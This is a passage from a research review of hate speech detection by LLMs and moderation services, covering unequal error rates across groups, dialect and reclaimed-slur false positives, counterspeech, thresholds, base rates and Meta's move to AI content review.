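|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women. The published excesses imply that it missed roughly 17 about immigrants and only roughly 13 about the other five groups combined. Nine of the 32 had altered spelling. These are partly repeats of the same failure, because Hy4 tended to miss a plain sentence and its misspelled version together. The intervals treat every template as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow, but the gap is much too large for this to explain.

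Wang and Song call the weakness structural because it appeared in BERT classifiers in 2021 and persists in models built and trained quite differently. It is avoidable, though, since MiniMax had almost no gap.

### The reasons the models gave

Hy4 did not label "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, citing "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech aimed at a group. Wang and Song looked for this contrast in every hateful template that a model missed for women but got right for some other group. In 22 of Hy4's 30 such templates, its stated reason for the miss was that no group was the target or that the hostility was personal, while its reason for another group mentioned that group's protected status. The contrast appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and neither of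 MiniMax's two. When Hy4 missed hate against immigrants, it often treated the sentence as an opinion on immigration policy.

These counts are weaker evidence than the misses themselves. Any model that answers "non-hateful" has to give a reason, so denials should be far more common among the misses than among the correct answers. The researchers counted reasons with search patterns. One pattern treats the phrase "toward a woman" as a sign of a personal reading, but there is no equivalent for Muslims or immigrants. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so unless a model had reasoned privately beforehand, it wrote the reason to fit a label it had already given.

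Some of the personal readings are defensible. In "I really am just going to murder that woman", "woman" is the ordinary word for the person. Most speakers would say "that trans person" only if the trait mattered to them, so the swapped sentence suggests a motive that the original doesn't. HateCheck's definition requires abuse of people for being members of a group, and the sentence about the woman arguably doesn't meet it. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which isn't about a particular individual.

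The models also tended to label personal abuse as hate speech when the sentence mentioned no group. All four gave the same wrong answer on 26 HateCheck cases, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, they flagged abuse of an individual or an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage". A general tendency to classify personal hostility as non-hateful therefore can't explain the gap for women.

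### Adding a definition

Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both remaining gaps were clearly above zero, so the definition didn't close them. Neither change was statistically significant, but the intervals for the change run from a reduction of about four points to an increase of half a point, so the definition may have helped DeepSeek considerably.

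For immigrants, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. HateCheck's definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 now missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. These extra misses also account for part of its apparent improvement on women. The excess for women is measured against the average of the other six groups, so 13 more misses for immigrants lower it by 13 / (6 × 325), or about 0.7 points, even if the model misses just as many sentences about women as before.

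Wang and Song conclude that models apply a definition's exclusions more reliably than its inclusions. The evidence on exclusions comes from one model and arguably reflects a fault in the definition, which omits immigrants, one of HateCheck's seven groups. A moderator can fix that by adding immigrants to the definition. The gap for women is harder to fix because the definition already names the relevant characteristic.

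### False positives and the make-up of the test

Wang and Song conclude that most apparent differences in false positives between groups come from the make-up of the test. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests only for some groups. On the 96 harmless templates shared by all seven groups, GLM's false-positive rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

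That seems right, except that they also attribute the remaining 3.6 points to reclaimed slurs, and the shared templates don't contain any. The remainder could be a small real difference or chance, since there are 28 combinations of model and group, and we would expect one or two to fall outside a 95% interval even if no gap existed. When a platform removes someone's reclaimed slur, the effect on that person is the same whether or not a swap test would detect the fault.

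Wang and Song name several limits of their study. They tested the models on templates, which are simpler than real posts, used only one definition of hate speech, and took HateCheck's labels as the standard. All four models come from providers based in China, although the test is in English.

### Other systems and real posts

In an earlier test, moderation services were less accurate for different groups. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Perspective API, on four existing datasets. It calculated an AUC for each group, which is the probability that a hateful text gets a higher score than a harmless one. The paper concludes that moderation was most accurate for women and much less accurate for LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. On the ToxiGen dataset, for example, Amazon's AUC was 86% for women and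 69% for LGBTQIA+ people.

In their table, OpenAI's endpoint is an exception to the general finding about women. On ToxiGen, its AUC was 82% for women, the lowest of the eight groups, and between 85% and 93% for the others. It also did relatively poorly on women in HateXplain. The texts about each group were different, so some may have been harder to classify.

Hartmann and colleagues also ran swap tests, replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one. Most marginalised groups got higher hate scores than their dominant counterparts. The difference was largest for LGBTQIA+ people and fairly small for women. The training data may explain this pattern. Annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing a neutral name for a marginalised group as hate speech, so a classifier trained on similar texts can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate speech.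 The word "women" appears in many everyday sentences and is probably a weaker sign. If so, relying on group names would cause false positives for some groups and missed hate speech against women.

Misogyny may also be missed because it differs from the hate that dominates general training data. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained two Polish classifiers to detect harmful posts in general. Their macro-F1 was 0.875 and 0.830 on new posts of the same kind, but only 0.568 and 0.507 when detecting misogyny in comments about a female celebrity. The same models reached about 0.76 after training on the misogyny dataset. The comments came from another platform and concerned a single controversy, so part of the drop would probably have occurred with any kind of hate. Biased labels could also contribute, since annotators sometimes treat sexist terms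 as merely offensive, as they did with the Davidson tweets.

Detection can also be poor for majority groups. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on the machine-written texts from HateBench. The classifier's F1 was 92.8% for texts about Christians, 73.8% for men and 63.5% for straight people. The texts differed between groups, and F1 also depends on how many of them are hateful, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the group's name.

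The best evidence on real comments and better-known models comes from Sachdeva and Boudol, who had nine LLMs rate 5,990 comments from MHS. They extended the severity scale they used for the raters with a term for each pair of model and target group. This term measures whether the model flags comments about that group more or less readily than expected, given how hateful people found the comments and how strict the model is in general. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce roughly 6 to 13.

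All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from human judgements, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily than expected and the less capable ones more readily. A model could differ from the human benchmark because the annotators were too lenient towards hate against Muslims. The results still show that unequal thresholds also occur outside HateCheck's artificial sentences and in models other than the four that Wang and Song tested.

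### Seven systems and 125 groups

Swap tests can also compare systems with one another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and had seven systems score them. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some" and a group, followed by a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most ended with one of 70 additions, which ranged from vague hostility to calls for violence. The paper mentions 55 hateful phrases, but its total of 958,500 hateful sentences fits 54:

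2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500,

where 71 stands for the 70 additions and the option of none. The slip has no bearing on the results.

Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. The systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, class or interests than about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. The table gives the average scores for two groups.

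| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | not stated |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

For "woke people", the highest and lowest scores are 0.53 apart. The scores aren't on one scale, so this gap doesn't mean that one system rated the sentences twice as hateful as another did. The endpoints return a confidence, Perspective returns a toxicity score, and the LLMs rated each sentence from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "moderate hate speech". If Fasching and Lelkes converted the ratings in the usual way, a 5 became (5 − 1) / 9 = 0.44. The endpoints also apply different cut-offs, in these data about 0.40 for OpenAI's and about 0.63 for Mistral's, so a score of 0.5 led to a flag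 only from OpenAI's.

Comparisons within one system avoid this problem. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same sentences almost twice as high for Christians as for "woke people", which fits its definition of hate, since that covers religion but not political views. Perspective, which measures toxicity regardless of the target's characteristics, scored the two groups similarly. The systems therefore disagree partly because they are meant to detect different things. The prompt for the LLMs didn't define hate speech, so it left open whether the term covers attacks on Nazis, racists and the rich, who are among the 125 groups.

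The sentences had no human labels, so the study measures disagreement between the systems and can't show which was right. Some sentences are also mild, such as the claim that some members of a group "are too sensitive". The LLMs date from 2024, and newer models may behave quite differently.

Fasching and Lelkes also compared each LLM's ratings with its decisions to flag, and found that the cut-off within a single LLM varied by group. Claude and GPT-4o, for instance, flagged almost everything that contained certain slurs, whatever rating they had given it. The endpoints used one fixed cut-off for all groups, but this doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because otherwise identical sentences can get different scores depending on the group they mention.

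### Praise that contains a slur

Some of Fasching and Lelkes's positive sentences had the form "All [SLUR] are great people". Across the seven systems, these sentences scored an average of 0.62 with the most severe anti-Black slur, 0.53 with antisemitic slurs and 0.52 with homophobic slurs. Scores differed sharply between systems. For anti-Black slurs, Claude's were between 0.86 and 1.00, and those of OpenAI's endpoint were between 0.02 and 0.14.

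Under Meta's policy, describing people with slurs is among the most serious attacks, so Claude's answer fits that policy better, at least when someone outside the group uses the word. A member of the group might mean the sentence sincerely, and a reader can't tell from the text who is speaking.

Scores for praise of extremists differed similarly. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Such sentences don't attack anyone directly, but they can endorse the Klan's views. Mistral's endpoint apparently reacted to the group's name and OpenAI's to the positive wording, and neither is a reliable sign of whether a sentence is hate speech.

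### Should a detector treat all groups alike?

Fasching and Lelkes argue that moderation looks arbitrary when identical content gets different results. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes adds that companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". This objection is strong when the differences are hidden, but weaker when two platforms publish different rules, since their labels ought to differ.

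Within one system, equal treatment could mean that a sentence gets the same score whichever group it mentions. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposed a version of this standard and described its main difficulty, which it calls asymmetric counterfactuals. "Black power" is the slogan of a movement for equality, but changing one word turns it into "white power", a slogan of white supremacists. A model that gave both the same label would be wrong about one of them. The comment about the unpunctual neighbours has the same problem. It reads as a joke when it is about the Swiss, because it contradicts the stereotype, but it repeats an old insult when it is about a people whom others have long called lazy.

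Hartmann and colleagues use a more flexible standard, equal error rates, under which the correct label may differ between groups but the detector should be wrong equally often for each. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can still differ because it also depends on how many of the comments about a group are hateful. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the hate against each of two groups and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments. If about half of the comments about the first group are hateful, 94% of its flags for that group are correct, but if about 5% of the comments about the second group are hateful, only 46% are. Far more harmless comments about the second group would therefore be removed for each hateful one.

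Neither standard settles which labels are correct, so law and history also matter. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as an act of discrimination that helps to deny its targets equal rights and opportunities. On that view, an insult to a dominant group may be rude without being hate speech, because it has no comparable power to exclude. The definition for Dynamic similarly leaves out attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. The opposing view is that a rule against attacking people for their race should protect people of every race. EU criminal law is closer to this view, since it lists characteristics such as race and religion and doesn't exclude majorities from protection. A rule that protects all groups equally is also easier to apply, because moderators don't have to decide which group is dominant in a given country or town.

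The gap for women doesn't fit either position and is best regarded as an error, whatever one thinks about insults to men or to white people. Theories based on historical disadvantage would protect women. EU criminal law leaves out sex, but that doesn't easily explain the gap, because the law also leaves out disability and sexual orientation, and Hy4 detected hate against disabled and gay people fairly reliably.

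People also differ in how much protection they want. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants judged whether identical comments should be removed. Women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were generally more likely to ask for removal. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants and 0.35 for Black participants, both higher than for white participants. Women and Asian participants asked for removal more often without rating the comments as more toxic. One threshold for all users will therefore satisfy some groups better than others. This matters for deciding whose preferences should set the threshold, but it doesn't show that an attack on one group should need stronger evidence than an attack on another.

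A platform that wants to distinguish between groups can say so in its policy and give the swapped sentences different correct labels in its tests. The model would then be wrong if it failed to flag "white power" (a miss) or flagged "black power" (a false positive). "Women are just so sickening" would still have the same correct label if "women" were replaced with any other group on the list.

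## Whose harmless speech is wrongly flagged?

Detectors often flag harmless speech by members of the groups that hate speech rules protect. This happens when they mention their own identity, use a dialect that annotators misread, call themselves by a slur, or quote an insult to object to it. Researchers have documented these errors in classifiers since 2017, and the errors persist in later moderation services and LLMs, though at very different rates.

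### How a group's name becomes a sign of hate

A classifier learns whatever separates hateful from harmless training examples, and a group's name can do that by accident. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

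0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual". Based only on the presence of the word "gay", a classifier would be right to rate a comment as more likely toxic than not, but it should lower that rating when the rest of the sentence is friendly. To learn the difference, it needs many harmless sentences containing the word, and the Wikipedia comments had too few.

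Training data can still teach a model to flag a word regardless of how it is used. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) merged ten human-labelled datasets into a single benchmark of "safe" and "unsafe" texts. One of the ten consists of Reddit comments containing slurs, and the benchmark counts 98% of them as unsafe, including non-derogatory uses and words that merely look like slurs. The paper's own model, trained on this material, scored a macro-F1 of 0.89, against 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Some of that lead may come from flagging words in this way.

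### African American English

Dialect can likewise trigger a false flag, even when the text mentions no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although to speakers of African American English the second sentence is just as harmless. The researchers also trained a classifier on the Davidson tweets. It labelled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white Americans.

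That result concerns the "offensive" label, although it is often cited as evidence about hate speech. The same classifier wrongly labelled only 0.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, against 3.8% of the others. A classifier trained on a second dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, was biased against the dialect on both labels. It wrongly labelled 26% of tweets in African American English as abusive, against 4.5% of the others, and 1.7% as hateful, against 0.8%. The harm to speakers of the dialect therefore depends heavily on whether a platform removes only hate speech or all offensive language.

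Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by two groups of people, those whose vocabulary resembled that of mainly Black neighbourhoods and those whose vocabulary resembled that of mainly white ones. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 4.9% of the first group's tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% for the second group. Nearly all the other labels were also applied more often to the first group's tweets.

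Nobody had labelled these tweets, so some of the flags may have been right. Two words that classifiers often flag, a variant of the n-word and "bitch", were also more common in the first group, but together they appeared in at most 4% of its tweets. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, it would still have flagged tweets with neither word that made up about 13% of the group's total, twice the share flagged in the second group.

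Part of the bias comes from annotators who don't recognise African American English as a dialect. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in this dialect.

| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect of the tweet | 33.1% | 23.2% |
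| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only condition are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. Context clearly changed the labels, but this doesn't prove the new labels were more accurate, because an annotator who excuses every rude tweet in the dialect would produce the same drop. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided labeling tweets as offensive so as not to seem prejudiced.

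Recent evidence on dialect is more limited. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would be ninefold but would not cause any text to be flagged. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during an LLM's training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and they often scored the mainstream English version higher. Training with such a reward model could bias an LLM against the dialect, but neither study measured how often current LLMs mistake the dialect for hate speech.

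### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* is the most extensive test of commercial services. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives the share of harmless texts each service flagged, then the share of hateful texts it missed. Civil Comments is a collection of fairly long reader comments.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
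|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% |

The 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because the service's reported accuracy of 70% implies that it missed about 54%.

Every service flagged at least two in five harmless posts from HateXplain. The published accuracies suggest that the test counted merely offensive posts as hateful. If so, the harmless posts were those that annotators had labelled normal. On ToxiGen, where hate is mostly implicit, most services flagged too little. Google's service flagged far too much everywhere. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

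To find out which words were responsible, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations and estimates how much each one adds to the score. For OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the five words that added most included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". In their identity-swap test, the word "gay" also raised scores, by an average of 0.24 over its dominant counterpart across all services and both harmless and hateful sentences. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05.

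Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Counterspeech made up 6 to 9% of each service's false positives, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. These shares depend on how much of each kind of text the datasets contain, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counterspeech. The researchers thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful.

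These results are for the services in mid-2024, before OpenAI introduced its current moderation model. They are good evidence that companies were selling services with a fault that Dixon and colleagues had described years earlier, but weaker evidence about what they sell now.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a harder case than a group's name, because the word is an insult when most other people use it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets, such as one wishing for "another queer coworker", from people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned these into 109 templates and inserted different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether the resulting tweets were harmful, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the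 author didn't.

Five language models did worst on texts that showed signs of an author from the group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. F1 can be this low even when a model catches every harmful text, if such texts are rare. For example, if only 5 of 100 texts were harmful, a model that caught all 5 and wrongly flagged 32 others would score 0.24. Wrongly flagging a third of harmless texts is still bad. The researchers had also chosen tweets that an existing classifier rated as highly toxic, so the error rate on ordinary posts by the same people is probably lower.

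Members of a group also disagree with each other about these words. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judge 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and "bitch". Agreement on whether a post used the slur in a reclaimed way, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers, so a wider sample might disagree even more.

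The same annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post, under different assumptions about who wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's identity-attack score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when the author was assumed to be an outsider and 0.42 when assumed to be Black. Perspective never scored a post with this word below 0.40, in effect treating every author as an outsider. For the other two slurs, the assumed author made little difference to the gap.

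Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems on these 300 posts. Kappa with the annotators' majority label was between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, lowest for the n-word and highest for "bitch". These kappas are weak evidence for their conclusion that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, though it may be true. The annotators themselves agreed no better than chance on the n-word, so their majority label is close to random on many posts, and no model could match it reliably. The annotators were also told to assume that the author of the post belonged to the group, but Chance and Chang don't include this assumption in their description of the models' task.

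Noisy labels don't excuse the moderation model WildGuard, however, because it flagged every post that the annotators considered reclaimed. WildGuard was built to screen requests to chatbots, not tweets, but a platform that used it on tweets would remove all such posts. Results for OpenAI's endpoint are harder to use, because the paper reports written explanations from an endpoint that returns only scores. The general models, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Newer systems may differ as much as the ones that Fasching and Lelkes compared on praise containing slurs.

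The problem extends beyond reclaimed slurs to other slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a dataset of queer slang and tests two older classifiers. Both gave their highest toxicity ratings to examples with reclaimed slurs and to some examples with other slang. One of the two helps filter Dolma, a text collection used to train LLMs. If such a filter removes harmless slang, a model has fewer chances to learn what the slang means.

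### Counterspeech and reports of abuse

Suppose someone answers the comment about the unpunctual neighbours with "'Nobody from that country has ever been on time' is what my boss says when he turns down my holiday requests." The reply repeats the stereotype to report it, which philosophers of language call mentioning words rather than using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors can tell the difference, using hateful statements paired with replies by human experts.

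Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. GPT-4's false positive rate varied by group, from 12% for replies about Jewish people and 9% for those about people of colour to about 1% for those about women and migrants. The replies differed between groups, so those about some groups may have repeated uglier material than those about others.

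GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag a reply when it had failed, in a separate question, to recognise that the reply only mentioned the words and did not use them. Across hate speech and misinformation, it flagged 16% of such replies and 5% of the rest. This supports the explanation that GPT-4 makes these errors because it confuses use with mention, although some texts may be harder to judge on both tasks.

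GPT-4 flagged 29% of the anti-hate replies that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that didn't. These percentages are consistent with two replies out of seven and six out of 83, which are too few to show whether quotation marks help or hurt. Experts also wrote these replies. People describing abuse they have just suffered may be angrier and less careful to separate their own words from the abuser's. One example is a tweet used by Dorn and colleagues, in which the writer jokes about being called a slur by a stranger.

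### The same classifier at two thresholds

Replacing Perspective with GPT-4 reduced both the number of harmless posts flagged and the number of hateful posts missed. If a platform keeps the same classifier, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 posts, 220 of them in African American English. The classifier tends to give posts in this dialect higher scores.

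| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts found, African American English | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Hateful posts found, other English | 45 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged, African American English | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Harmless posts flagged, other English | 14 of 700 (2%) | 63 of 700 (9%) |

Lowering the threshold catches 25 more hateful posts but wrongly flags 89 more harmless ones. Posts in African American English make up 22% of the harmless posts but about half of those wrongly flagged at the lower threshold. If much of the hate is aimed at Black people, the lower threshold protects them from more of it but also removes more of their own harmless posts.

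Hartmann and colleagues found services near both extremes. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged hardly any harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 83%, so it often scored hateful texts above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published advice on interpreting its scores, while most of the other companies left customers to choose a threshold themselves.

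Ghimire argues that the threshold does more harm than the biased score, because it turns the score into a decision about someone's post. This is right for automatic removal, but scores can also be used to order comments for review. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that reviews comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, where comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than the rest.

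### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to add the missing harmless examples to the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, matching them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They measured bias by summing the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each of 51 identity terms and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages left it at 77.7. Each difference can be at most 1, so 51 terms can't add up to more than 51. The totals presumably combine the ten training runs of each model, which would put the average gap at about 15 percentage points before and 10 after. Overall AUC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. However, most of the gap remained, and the remedy covers only the terms that someone has listed.

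Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if its internal representation of a text reveals the dialect. They report far fewer false positives on African American English with little loss in detecting hate speech. Both methods require access to the training process, so a forum that rents a moderation service can't use either.

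A prompt is easier to change. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, included examples, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements detected fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. That is a good trade-off on this material, although the written reasoning adds to the cost. The researchers also warn that people could disguise hate as counterspeech to avoid being flagged.

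Giving models a definition of reclaimed use had mixed results. In Chance and Chang's test, it improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 worse. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma improved most, with F1 for reclaimed posts rising from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence exempting reclaimed language. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A higher threshold for flagging posts would therefore have achieved much of the gain, with the same risk of missing real abuse.

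Annotators judge the same slur differently depending on who wrote it, so Dorn and colleagues tried telling models who was speaking. They saw only limited improvement, with or without step-by-step reasoning. A platform would also have to know or guess its users' race, gender identity and sexual orientation, which many people have good reason to keep private, and anyone could claim a false identity to get away with a slur. Even reliable information wouldn't settle every case. When Chance and colleagues told annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, their agreement on whether to report a post was still below 0.21 for all three slurs.

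In the invented example, separate thresholds of 0.8 for African American English and 0.5 for everything else would flag 83 harmless posts instead of 123 and find 81 hateful posts instead of 85. The false positive rates would be nearly equal, at 10% and 9%. But the platform would now find 75% of the hate written in African American English and 83% of the rest, so people attacked in that dialect, many of them Black, would have less protection. None of the studies above tested separate thresholds on real posts. The method would also need a second classifier to identify the dialect, and dialect is an unreliable guide to race, because many African Americans don't write in African American English and some other people do.

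## What happens when platforms act on these labels?

Because hate speech is rare on platforms, even a classifier that does well in tests can lead them to remove more harmless posts than hateful ones. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful comments and 95% of other comments. The table shows what it would flag in a million comments, starting with a collection that has about the same share of hateful comments as ETHOS.

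| Share of comments that are hateful | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 418,000 | 28,000 | 94% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

The last row is plausible. In November 2020, Culliford reported for Reuters that Facebook's first estimate of how common hate speech was on its platform was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views. That estimate counts views rather than posts, and Facebook's rules have changed since, but Tonneau and colleagues also found a rate well below 1% on Twitter, at 0.29%.

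The number of wrongful removals depends mainly on how often the classifier flags harmless posts, and most test sets are too small to measure this precisely enough. If 1% of comments are hateful, a classifier can wrongly flag only about one harmless comment in 1,000 for 90% of its flags to be right. The ETHOS dataset has 565 harmless comments, so a classifier that flagged none of them might still wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless comments in general. More than a third of its flags would then be wrong.

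A platform can also check flagged posts a second time before removing them. If the second reviewer is also right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, precision at a base rate of 1% rises from 16% to 78%, while the share of hate speech found falls from 95% to 90%. The benefit shrinks if the two make the same mistakes. If the first LLM misreads a quoted slur, a second LLM may well misread it too, and so may an LLM that handles the author's appeal.

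### Meta's move to more advanced AI

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, once they consistently did better than its current methods. It would rely less on outside vendors for content review. People would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words.

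The announcement gave test results for scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not for hate speech. For sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Success on these tasks may not carry over to hate speech. Whether a website really belongs to a sporting goods shop is a factual question, while careful readers can disagree about the comment on unpunctual neighbours. The 98% figure describes the languages the systems cover, not their accuracy in each, and detectors have done worse in some languages than in others.

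By June, Meta's timetable looked shorter. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cited a Financial Times report that AI already handled 50% of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. These percentages refer to tasks, not staff as the headline suggests. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats, so it may not cover everything users post.

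On November 25 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who called the change a mess. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises them in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta denied that enforcement depends on political affiliation or advocacy. It said that in its latest tests the systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" while finding 10% more violations.

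If both figures are right, the improvement is modest. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. With 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more correct ones, the AI would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly. About 92% of its removals would then be correct, compared with 90% for the human reviewers. Meta's statement doesn't make clear whether a "mistake" means only a wrongful removal or also a violation that the system left up.

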